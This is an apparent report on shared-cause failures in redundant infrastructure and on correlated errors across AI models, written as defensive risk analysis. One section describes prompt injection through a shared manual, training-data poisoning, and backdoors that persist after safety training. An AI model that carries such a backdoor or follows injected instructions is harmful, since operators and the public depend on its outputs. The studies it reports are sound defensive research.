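The system had a live primary database and a backup. The FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator that also runs air traffic control, said in a preliminary finding that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while trying to correct the synchronization between the two. It found no evidence of an attack. In that finding, it did not fully explain why the backup could not take over, but its remedy suggests that the synchronization process had been able to copy the damage to the backup. The acting administrator, Billy Nolen, said in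 Senate testimony quoted in SANS's *NewsBites* that the FAA had added a delay to the synchronization so that bad data in one database could not affect the backup.

This resembles a cascade as well as a common-cause failure, because the damage begins in one database and spreads to the other through the link that keeps them synchronized. A backup from a different supplier would not necessarily help, since it would copy the same deletion. Delaying the copying helps if somebody notices the fault in time. If the backup runs an hour behind, staff have an hour to stop the copying. However, the database they then switch to lacks the last hour of notices, which they have to recover from elsewhere before pilots can rely on it.

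The FAA also began to require more than one person to be present for work on the database, which makes a mistaken deletion less likely but does not limit the damage from one. *After 2023 outage that paused flights nationwide, FAA now has backup system*, an article by FedScoop (2024), reported that the agency had confirmed a contingency system was in place. The FAA already had a second copy of the database in January 2023, but it seems to have lacked a second way of providing the service.

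### The same update channel

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that companies install on their computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between releases of new sensor versions, CrowdStrike sends out small configuration files, called Rapid Response Content, to deal with new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

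The fault had been present since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the sensor never tried to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the rule because it was written to expect the sensor to supply 21 values. The automated tests missed the fault because all 12 test cases accepted any value in the 21st field.

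Machines then became stuck in a restart loop, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

A standby Windows computer gave no protection if it ran the same sensor and received the same file. A standby running Linux or macOS would have escaped this fault even with CrowdStrike installed, because those systems do not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Geer blamed market concentration for the scale of the outage, though others dispute this. Whatever the supplier's market share, an operator could lose both a primary system and its backup if the two took updates from the same place at the same time.

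CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and expanded its tests. More generally, it now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger ones, pausing at each stage to look for crashes. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

Staged updates limit how many users a bad file reaches, but the file still reaches both an operator's primary and its backup if they are in the same early group. An operator that controls its update schedule can separate the two by putting the backup in a later group. The backup then lacks the newest protection for a time, which matters if an attacker is already using the technique the update is meant to detect.

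The Falcon sensor also contains AI models that detect threats. CrowdStrike says the faulty content was separate from these models, so the incident is not evidence that AI detection caused the crash. It does show how a configuration file can receive less scrutiny than software. Each new version of the sensor goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the configuration files current at the time, but CrowdStrike sends out more files afterward.

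### When the update feeds a machine-learning model

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It began with a file for a machine-learning model that scores each request to indicate whether it came from a person or a bot. The file lists the traits, or "features", that the model uses. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

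Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file did not specify which database to read, so after the change it also read a second one with the same columns and began to fill the file with duplicate features. The model normally used about 60 features, and the new file exceeded the 200 for which the software had reserved memory. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles incoming traffic, could not handle the error and crashed, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

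For a while the network kept recovering and failing again, because engineers had updated only part of the database and some of the new files were good. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which ran on infrastructure independent of Cloudflare, also went down. The status page's failure turned out to be a coincidence. Staff eventually stopped the system from generating new files and distributed an older one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, although Cloudflare (2025) put the outage at about two hours and ten minutes in its later improvement plan.

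An incomplete database query, an unchecked file and an unhandled error caused the crash, not a bad prediction by the model. All three faults could have occurred in software with no AI. The AI component contributed indirectly, because a detector needs frequent new data to keep up with changing traffic, and this gave Cloudflare a reason to send the file to every machine within minutes, without a staged rollout. An electricity or water company that adds a model to its operations may start receiving a similar stream of files, and a second model that reads the same stream would not be an independent backup.

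The older version of the proxy, which some customers still used, did not crash, but it gave all traffic a score of zero. Sites with rules to block bots therefore turned away real visitors, while sites that did not use the scores were unaffected. The AI component's output was wrong because the software around the model had failed to give it usable features, so the fault again lay outside the model.

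The two versions of the proxy gave Cloudflare some accidental diversity. At 13:05, before they had found the cause, engineers moved two internal services to the older version, and the damage decreased. On 5 December, it was the older version that began to return errors, after engineers turned off an internal test rule through a system that changes the whole network within seconds, as Converge Digest reported. Cloudflare (2025) estimates that this affected customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic, for about 25 minutes. Two incidents are too few to calculate a correlation, but they fit the idea that different programs tend to fail on different inputs. This diversity has limits, since both versions malfunctioned in November when they received the same bad file.

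Cloudflare responded with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which requires configuration changes to go out in stages with automatic rollback, as the company's software releases already did (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete.

The programme itself caused an outage. Engineers had set out to automate a risky manual task, the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new software was meant to request only the addresses awaiting deletion but left that setting blank. The database therefore returned every address, and the software began deleting them. It removed about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped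 it. Most customers kept their service because the deletions happened one after another. Cloudflare had not yet finished the safeguards that should have caught the error, and it now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too widely.

### The same network for service and repair

During the November outage, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Rogers, one of Canada's main telecommunications companies, had a much worse version of this problem on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone and internet service for about a day, and Rogers' own engineers lost the network they needed to make repairs.

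Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, traces the failure to 4:43 a.m., when staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed to the core. The filter looked unnecessary in the configuration file. Without it, routing information flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept, and exhausted their memory and processors. They began to fail within two minutes.

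Rogers originally rated the upgrade high risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm lowered the sixth phase's rating to low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. The success of the earlier phases was poor evidence that the sixth, which made a different change, was safe.

Rogers had redundancy and some diversity. It had duplicate equipment in each region for its mobile services, and it bought its core routers from a different manufacturer than the routers that fed them. Neither helped, because the duplicate mobile equipment depended on the core, and traffic had to pass through both makes of router. Diversity can provide a backup only when either system can do the job without the other.

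The network engineers used to manage equipment remotely also ran over the core. When the core failed, they could not reach the routers or read the error logs, and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Its network operations centre had no connection through another company. Most staff used Rogers phones, so they could not easily call one another until Rogers sent them competitors' SIM cards. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because Rogers had made several changes that night and they did not know which one to reverse.

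A mobile phone that loses its own network can use a competitor's to call 9-1-1. This backup failed for many phones because Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so the phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Some calls got through on older parts of the network when the core was intermittently working, and some newer phones switched to another carrier automatically. The outage also cascaded to customers elsewhere, who lost services that depended on Rogers, including Interac, which runs electronic payments in Canada. A shop with separate internet and mobile contracts from Rogers could have lost card payments on both.

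Rogers has since limited how much routing information its core routers accept. It has also built a physically and logically separate management network, connected its operations centre and other critical sites through other companies, and given incident staff a second way to communicate. These changes would help engineers see a future fault in the core and start repairing it sooner, though they would not prevent it.

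Rogers also decided to build separate cores for mobile and fixed-line traffic, so that one could survive the loss of the other. That work was unfinished when Xona Partners wrote their assessment. Xona Partners did not consider the single core a design flaw, since many large operators use one for both kinds of traffic to balance cost and performance. In a July 2024 letter to Rogers (*Telecom*, 2024), the CRTC said that the company's measures had addressed the cause and that Rogers had confirmed carrying out the recommended ones. The two cores may still fail together if Rogers runs the same router software on both and sends them a faulty configuration at the same time.

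### The same settings in separately owned equipment

On 10 July 2024, many data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the electricity grid without warning. The data centres belonged to separate companies with their own backups, which worked as intended but together disturbed the grid.

NERC's January 2025 *Incident Review* describes how a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Automatic equipment at each end of the line disconnected it and then, as is normal practice, tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. The grid's protection equipment worked correctly every time.

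Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage drops, and many switch back as soon as it recovers. But some also count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the control system moves the data centre to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The rule protects each owner's computers from an unstable supply, but when many owners choose it, the grid loses all their data centres at once.

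A grid must balance supply and demand, so a sudden loss of demand raises its frequency and voltage. In 2024 the frequency rose only slightly, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports it. NERC did not consider either increase dangerous, so the event is a warning rather than a case of joint failure. If a much larger loss of demand destabilized the grid, the data centres would still have their generators, but customers without generators would have no backup.

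It is not clear how much of the demand ran on identical settings. NERC describes three common patterns of response and many variations among manufacturers and owners. One type of backup, which supplies power from a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, usually has to be returned to the grid by hand after a single voltage dip. Still, NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the counting rule and the line's reconnection attempts. Power Magazine notes that the counting equipment did not account for standard practice for reconnecting lines. Neither the grid operator nor the data centres made an obvious mistake given their own aims.

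A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to their generators. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM's preliminary estimate of the total is about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two losses. Shared settings explained most of the 2024 loss, but in 2026 some data centres also disconnected because others had. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

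Artificial intelligence is part of the reason these sites are growing, but ordinary protection equipment, not AI, disconnected them, and the same thing happens at sites with no AI. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that grid companies study how much demand a fault might remove, account for this when setting up automatic reconnection, and agree with large customers on how fast their demand may return. A gradual return matters because a thousand megawatts coming back at once would disturb the grid again.

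The most direct fix would be a "ride-through" requirement, which obliges equipment to stay connected through brief dips that the grid clears normally. Varying the settings across sites would also help, since fewer sites would disconnect at the same instant, but owners would have to coordinate with competitors. Grid operators had the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose equipment also disconnected too readily, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

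Data centres are still outside NERC's mandatory standards. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says NERC must act now to reduce the risks. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM says that first set will not cover ride-through, and it expects standards for ride-through in 2027. David Souder, a PJM executive, said such requirements need to be in place before the demand connects.

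## Why different AI models make the same errors

The systems in the previous section failed together because they shared code, data, an update channel, a network or settings, all of which an engineer can in principle find by inspection. AI models can also fail together because their developers trained them in similar ways, which is harder to see. Two foundation models from rival companies may give the same wrong answer for this reason, even if they run on separate computers and share no code. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, but some of the risk remains when they rely on different ones.

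### From one shared model to separately built ones

Many services can run on a single model without their users knowing. Ghanem points out that two organizations can meet a widely used software verification standard's definition of independence, which is technical, managerial and financial, and still license the same model. A flaw in the model would then affect both, as would the supplier's decision to withdraw it.

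Asking the same model twice helps only a little. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second answer may differ from the first. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The differences between each model's answers and its own average for the same question were almost uncorrelated. Averaging many answers removes those differences but leaves the model's average error, which every copy shares.

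Developers also build new models by taking an existing model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and training them further for a new purpose. The new model may have a different name and owner but keep many of the old model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model from Meta that can interpret images with a slightly earlier, text-only Llama model. On the questions that both got wrong, the two models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is consistent with one being based on the other.

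Models from different companies make less similar errors, but those errors are far from independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the failures of 15 models from nine developers. On a mix of fairly easy tests, the correlation averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In another comparison, repeated answers from one strong model had a correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had an average correlation of 0.42. Most of the reduction in correlation therefore came from using a different model, and choosing one from a different developer added little.

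*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a larger gap among 17 models that interpret both images and text, with a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Together, the 17 models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. If a power company asked all of them whether a photograph showed a damaged insulator and they agreed, it would have far less evidence than 17 independent answers would provide.

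### How often two models agree when both are wrong

Kim and colleagues carried out the largest of these comparisons. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers.

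When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

However, even unrelated test-takers might choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes much of this to attractive options. Such options could produce much of the agreement even if the models had little else in common. Whatever the cause, a backup that makes the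 same mistake as the primary gives an operator no protection against it.

Simple agreement is also a poor measure because accurate models agree most of the time by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that corrects for this, which they call CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

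κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add the results for each question, and average over all questions. If each model simply picks one option, this is the share of questions on which they pick the same one. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then:

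Expected agreement = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The first term is the chance that two independent models both choose the right answer, and the second is the chance that they choose the same wrong one. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, positive when they agree more often, up to a maximum of 1, and negative when they agree less often.

Two accurate models may give little protection as a pair. Suppose each answers 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The table compares a pair that fails independently with a pair whose failures have a correlation of 0.46 and whose wrong answers match 60% of the time. The correlation is Chen's figure for models from different developers on the easier tests, and the 60% match rate is from Helm. Because these figures come from different tests, the result is only an illustration.

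| Result per 1,000 questions | Independent models | Correlated models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 851 |
| Only one right | 180 | 98 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 7 | 20 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3 | 31 |

The primary is wrong on 100 questions in both columns. An independent backup would answer 90 of those correctly, but the correlated one answers only 49. Some operators might instead use the second model as a checker and treat any disagreement as an alarm. The correlated checker would catch 69 of the primary's errors and miss 31, while an independent one would miss 3. The correlated checker would still be useful, but agreement between the models would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

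The problem is hard to notice from overall agreement alone, which rises from about 81% to 88% while the number of undetected errors grows about tenfold. CAPA rises from 0 to about 0.37.

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions and every pair fails independently. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, and the pairwise correlations would be zero either way. Chen argues that anyone combining models should measure directly how often all of them fail. When 67 models attempted 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

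Majority voting cannot correct an error that every model makes, and it can outvote a correct answer that only some models give. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect of such correlations across a labour market. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this increase is legitimate, because employers who ranked applicants accurately would also agree about who was unsuitable. But the simulation shows how the same people can lose every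 opportunity even when the organizations judging them have not all bought the same product.

### Why the errors coincide

The most obvious shared source of error is training data. Developers train on much the same public text and code, so a common mistake in that material can reach many models. Ghanem distinguishes training data from a model's lineage, its tuning, and the tools and documents around it. Switching vendors changes the tuning and may change the lineage, but the old and new models usually share much of their training data. Commercial developers seldom publish their full training data, so outsiders can't easily measure the overlap.

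A similar architecture (the arrangement of a model's internal calculations) and similar tuning can also produce similar errors. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 points. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by 2.2 points. Together, the features they recorded explained between about a third and three-fifths of the variation between pairs of models. Other causes may explain the rest, including training data, which they did not measure directly.

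Models can also share errors because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The second model can learn the first one's mistakes along with its abilities. A company can distill another company's model without access to its weights, so the two models may look unrelated in their technical descriptions.

Models may also make more of the same errors as they become more capable. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models had more matching errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity on their measure rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. They also reported preliminary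 results suggesting that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse the trend.

One possible reason that errors become more similar as models become more capable is that capable models no longer fail on easy questions, so their remaining errors fall on questions that are hard for all models. This would follow from the Eckhardt–Lee model of separately written programs. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain most of the trend.

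Another possible explanation is that some of the official answers are wrong. Two models that both give the true answer would then appear to share an error, and this would happen more often as models improved. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checked for this in its estimation questions. It flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%. Wrong official answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the shared error on those questions, though the convergence trend comes from a different set of questions.

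None of these studies isolates a cause by changing one feature and holding the rest constant. That would require training several large models that differed only in, say, their data. An operator can still try to find a pair of models that make different errors in practice.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to do this in September 2026 without access to the models' weights or training data. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so if two texts have similar patterns, they take up less space together than the sum of their separate sizes. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is:

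D(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they take up 150 bytes when joined, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. If they take up 220 bytes, the compressor found no shared patterns and the distance is 1. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the bytes in each response and repeated the calculation. They used the result to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared. They call the remainder, which depends on the order of the text, inferred generative-process diversity.

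On ten separate sets of test questions, the more diverse pairs of these models tended to share fewer wrong answers, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average rank correlation between diversity and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most diverse. Similarity of meaning barely predicted shared errors.

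The relationship had the same direction in all ten tests, but its interval excluded zero in only four. The measure accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank (−0.216 squared), so it is a weak guide to choosing a particular pair. Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining the most diverse models makes a system more reliable.

The study's score for shared errors improves on a comparison with random choice because it accounts for wrong options that are especially tempting. But the estimate of how tempting each option is comes from the answers of the other models in the study. The score can therefore leave out some errors that all the models share because of how developers trained them, so a pair with a low score may still fail together often.

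### What multiple-choice tests cannot show about a control room

A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so a model only has to recognize it. Chen tested how much this matters by removing the options from 79 graduate-level science questions. This raised the number of questions that every model got wrong from zero to ten (12.7%) and lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51%.

Guessing is part of the explanation. If dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will often be right by luck, so failure by every model looks rarer than it would be in open-ended work. The result is also limited because it rests on only ten questions, the study has a single author, and five language models graded the free answers. If those graders shared blind spots, they would make some of the same mistakes.

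Models' errors are also correlated on other kinds of task. In the estimation tests with small models, different models' average errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limited the effect of extreme values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because people or models that give an event the same odds will be wrong by the same amount whatever the outcome. The comparison would be more convincing if the human forecasters had answered the same questions as the models.

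Control-room work differs from all of these tests because nobody gives the operator a list of actions that includes the right one. An AI system that assists the operator has to notice that something is wrong, find the relevant information and recommend a safe action in time. Two models might both overlook a stuck sensor, or one might recommend the right switching action ten minutes too late. A test that scores a single answer does not measure either failure.

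Benchmark questions are also a poor sample of the situations in which a backup matters most. Developers can find plenty of text about ordinary faults but few records of a particular grid collapsing in a particular way, so models that perform well on routine questions may have little relevant training for such an event. It is hard to say whether their errors would be more or less alike in that case.

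Two models can also fail together without either one reasoning badly. If both receive the same false voltage reading, they may recommend the same dangerous action, much as one flight plan stopped both UK flight-planning channels. In a working system, each model also has tools, instructions and a memory of earlier events. Tieman and Markou did not include these in their tests, but note that they might increase or reduce the diversity between models.

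A grid operator therefore cannot use the correlations in this section directly in a safety calculation. They are good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, but the correlation for a control-room task might be higher or lower. To measure it, the operator would need to run the primary system and its backup through the same past incidents and simulated emergencies and count the cases where both fail.

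### Inputs and documents that mislead several models

An attacker can deliberately look for shared errors. Adversarial inputs are images, text or other data altered to make a model fail. An input built to mislead one model sometimes misleads another, which researchers call transfer. Ghanem lists transferable inputs among the risks of shared lineage. An attacker who cannot experiment on an operator's private system may be able to practise on a publicly available model from the same family.

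An attacker may not need to understand either model if both read the same material. Someone who plants misleading instructions in a maintenance manual can reach every assistant that consults it. Running the assistants on models from different companies may help if one model resists the instructions better, but the shared manual still exposes them all to the same attack.

Attackers can also act earlier, by poisoning the training data with material meant to change how the finished model behaves. Ghanem cites research in which a few specially written files led a code-writing model to suggest insecure code, including for one chosen project. He also cites research showing that the large collections of web data used to train models could be poisoned at modest cost. If two developers collect the same poisoned page, both of their models may pick up the flaw, even if the developers have no contact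 with each other.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) and added documents to the training data that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 of these documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size tested. The largest model had over twenty times as much training data as the smallest, so the poisoned share of its data was far smaller.

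This weakens the idea that a bigger model is safer because it dilutes bad material. It also means a large primary and a smaller backup could both be vulnerable to the same set of documents. But the experiment did not test models from two companies that had independently collected the same pages. Each company filters its data differently, so an attacker would have to get enough documents past both sets of filters.

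The backdoor was also simple, since producing nonsense on command is easier than giving a grid operator a plausible but dangerous instruction. The largest model tested was small compared with leading commercial systems. The result does not show whether the same number of documents would work for more complicated behaviour, or whether the backdoor would survive all of a developer's training before release. Safety training may not remove a backdoor. Ghanem cites a preprint in which a model that inserted exploitable bugs after a trigger kept doing so after further safety training.

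### The same faults in separate programs

Shared errors can also enter infrastructure through software that AI wrote, even if the software does not use AI when it runs. AI models learn to program largely from public code, including its mistakes, and may repeat those mistakes in programs for different customers. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had a vulnerability. The models produced vulnerable programs at only slightly different rates and made broadly the same errors.

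*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether programs written by AI models fail at the same time. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The team discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests and ran the rest through a larger set.

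On ordinary tests, an average of about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure rose to about 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

A majority vote of five programs still raised average reliability slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the programming language helped slightly, but changing the prompt style made almost no difference. An operator who asks one model for a second program in a "creative" style therefore probably won't get a useful backup.

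The experiment also gives some evidence against convergence. Programs by stronger models failed in ways less like those of other models, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in similar ways. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, accuracy and similarity rose together. The studies measure different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. The programming study also left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models. It is too early to assume that the next generation of models will be more alike at every task.

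The researchers inspected the failed programs by hand and often found that the same fault had caused different patterns of failure. Two programs might fail different tests and still be open to the same attack, so test results alone can make programs look more independent than they are. However, contest problems are short and precisely specified, so the figures may not apply to a large control system.

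Some shared faults originate in the specification. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification was not entirely clear about which of two angles a program should use. Several programs failed because the angle they used led to the same kind of precision problem as in the Knight–Leveson experiment. Hiring another supplier does not prevent such faults if both suppliers work from the same unclear specification.

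Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs from different coding agents. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs. A check that works in a different way may be more useful than another AI-written version. Ghanem recommends conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs, which do not share a model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. However, they cannot detect when the specification itself is wrong.

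### Testing whether two models share an origin

An operator that wants to avoid buying the same model twice can start by asking its suppliers which base model each product uses. Developers of open models usually name the base model they started from, but sellers of proprietary models often do not, and a company that resells AI services may not know.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts to models and reading their replies. If two models produce the same output much more often than unrelated models do, the test flags one as derived from the other. Across collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs.

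A miss rate of 10% to 20% is high for an operator who wants proof that a backup is separate. The tests also used small models, with at most four billion parameters, so they do not establish how well the method works on large commercial systems, particularly if a supplier has a reason to hide where its model came from.

In extreme cases, matching errors can be stronger evidence of a link between models. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and another from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These questions made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no publicly stated link between the models. Agreement this close needs an explanation, but it cannot show whether the models shared weights, outputs or something else.

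Less extreme patterns are harder to interpret. *Hidden Clones* sorted its 17 models into eight groups by their errors alone. These groups scored 0.42 on one measure of how well they matched the models' real families, where 0 is random sorting and 1 is a perfect match. Among the 15 small models that made numerical estimates, errors within a family were not distinguishably more alike than errors across families, so the method would have been little help in finding related models there.

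Ghanem suggests testing for shared training data by planting distinctive but harmless text in public sources. If two later models can both reproduce the text, their developers probably collected it from the same place. If they cannot, that is only weak evidence against shared training data, because a model may have trained on a passage without being able to repeat it.

Each of these methods is better at finding a link than at ruling one out. Even a perfect test of origin would not establish that a backup is independent, since models with no known common origin still make many of the same errors. The operator would also have to measure how often the primary model and the backup fail together on its own tasks, which takes many cases. Chen found no failure common to all the models in 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate extended to 3%. An operator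 would have to repeat the measurement whenever a supplier replaced either model.

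## Losing access to several AI services at once

An operator has no backup if both of its AI models become unavailable at once, even if the two never make the same mistake. Equipment or software can fail at the supplier, or at a cloud company or data centre that the supplier depends on. An operator can also lose access because the supplier pauses a model over a safety concern, a contract ends in a dispute, or a government orders the supplier to cut customers off. Accuracy tests would not predict any of these outages, because none of them involves a wrong answer.

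OpenAI had three technical outages within two weeks in July 2026, each with a different cause. According to OpenAI (2026), a routing change on 14 July sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too small a share of the available capacity, and service recovered after about 40 minutes. On 23 July, OpenAI lost traffic into and out of one region because network maintenance failed at an infrastructure supplier. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second disruption. The outage lasted nearly seven hours in total. On 25 July, OpenAI sent out a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. Engineers reversed the update, but a separate bug in the deployment system led to a second round of errors.

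A customer with a second AI supplier could have kept working through the first and third of these. On 23 July, it would also have needed a supplier that did not depend on the same provider's network in the same region.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government withdrawing a model began on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive that day, issued on national security grounds. It required Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed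 the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off as well, saying only that this was "to ensure compliance". It probably did so because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, since a billing address does not establish nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Foreign users could have regained access with an export licence, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), but that would not have helped anyone who needed the model that evening.

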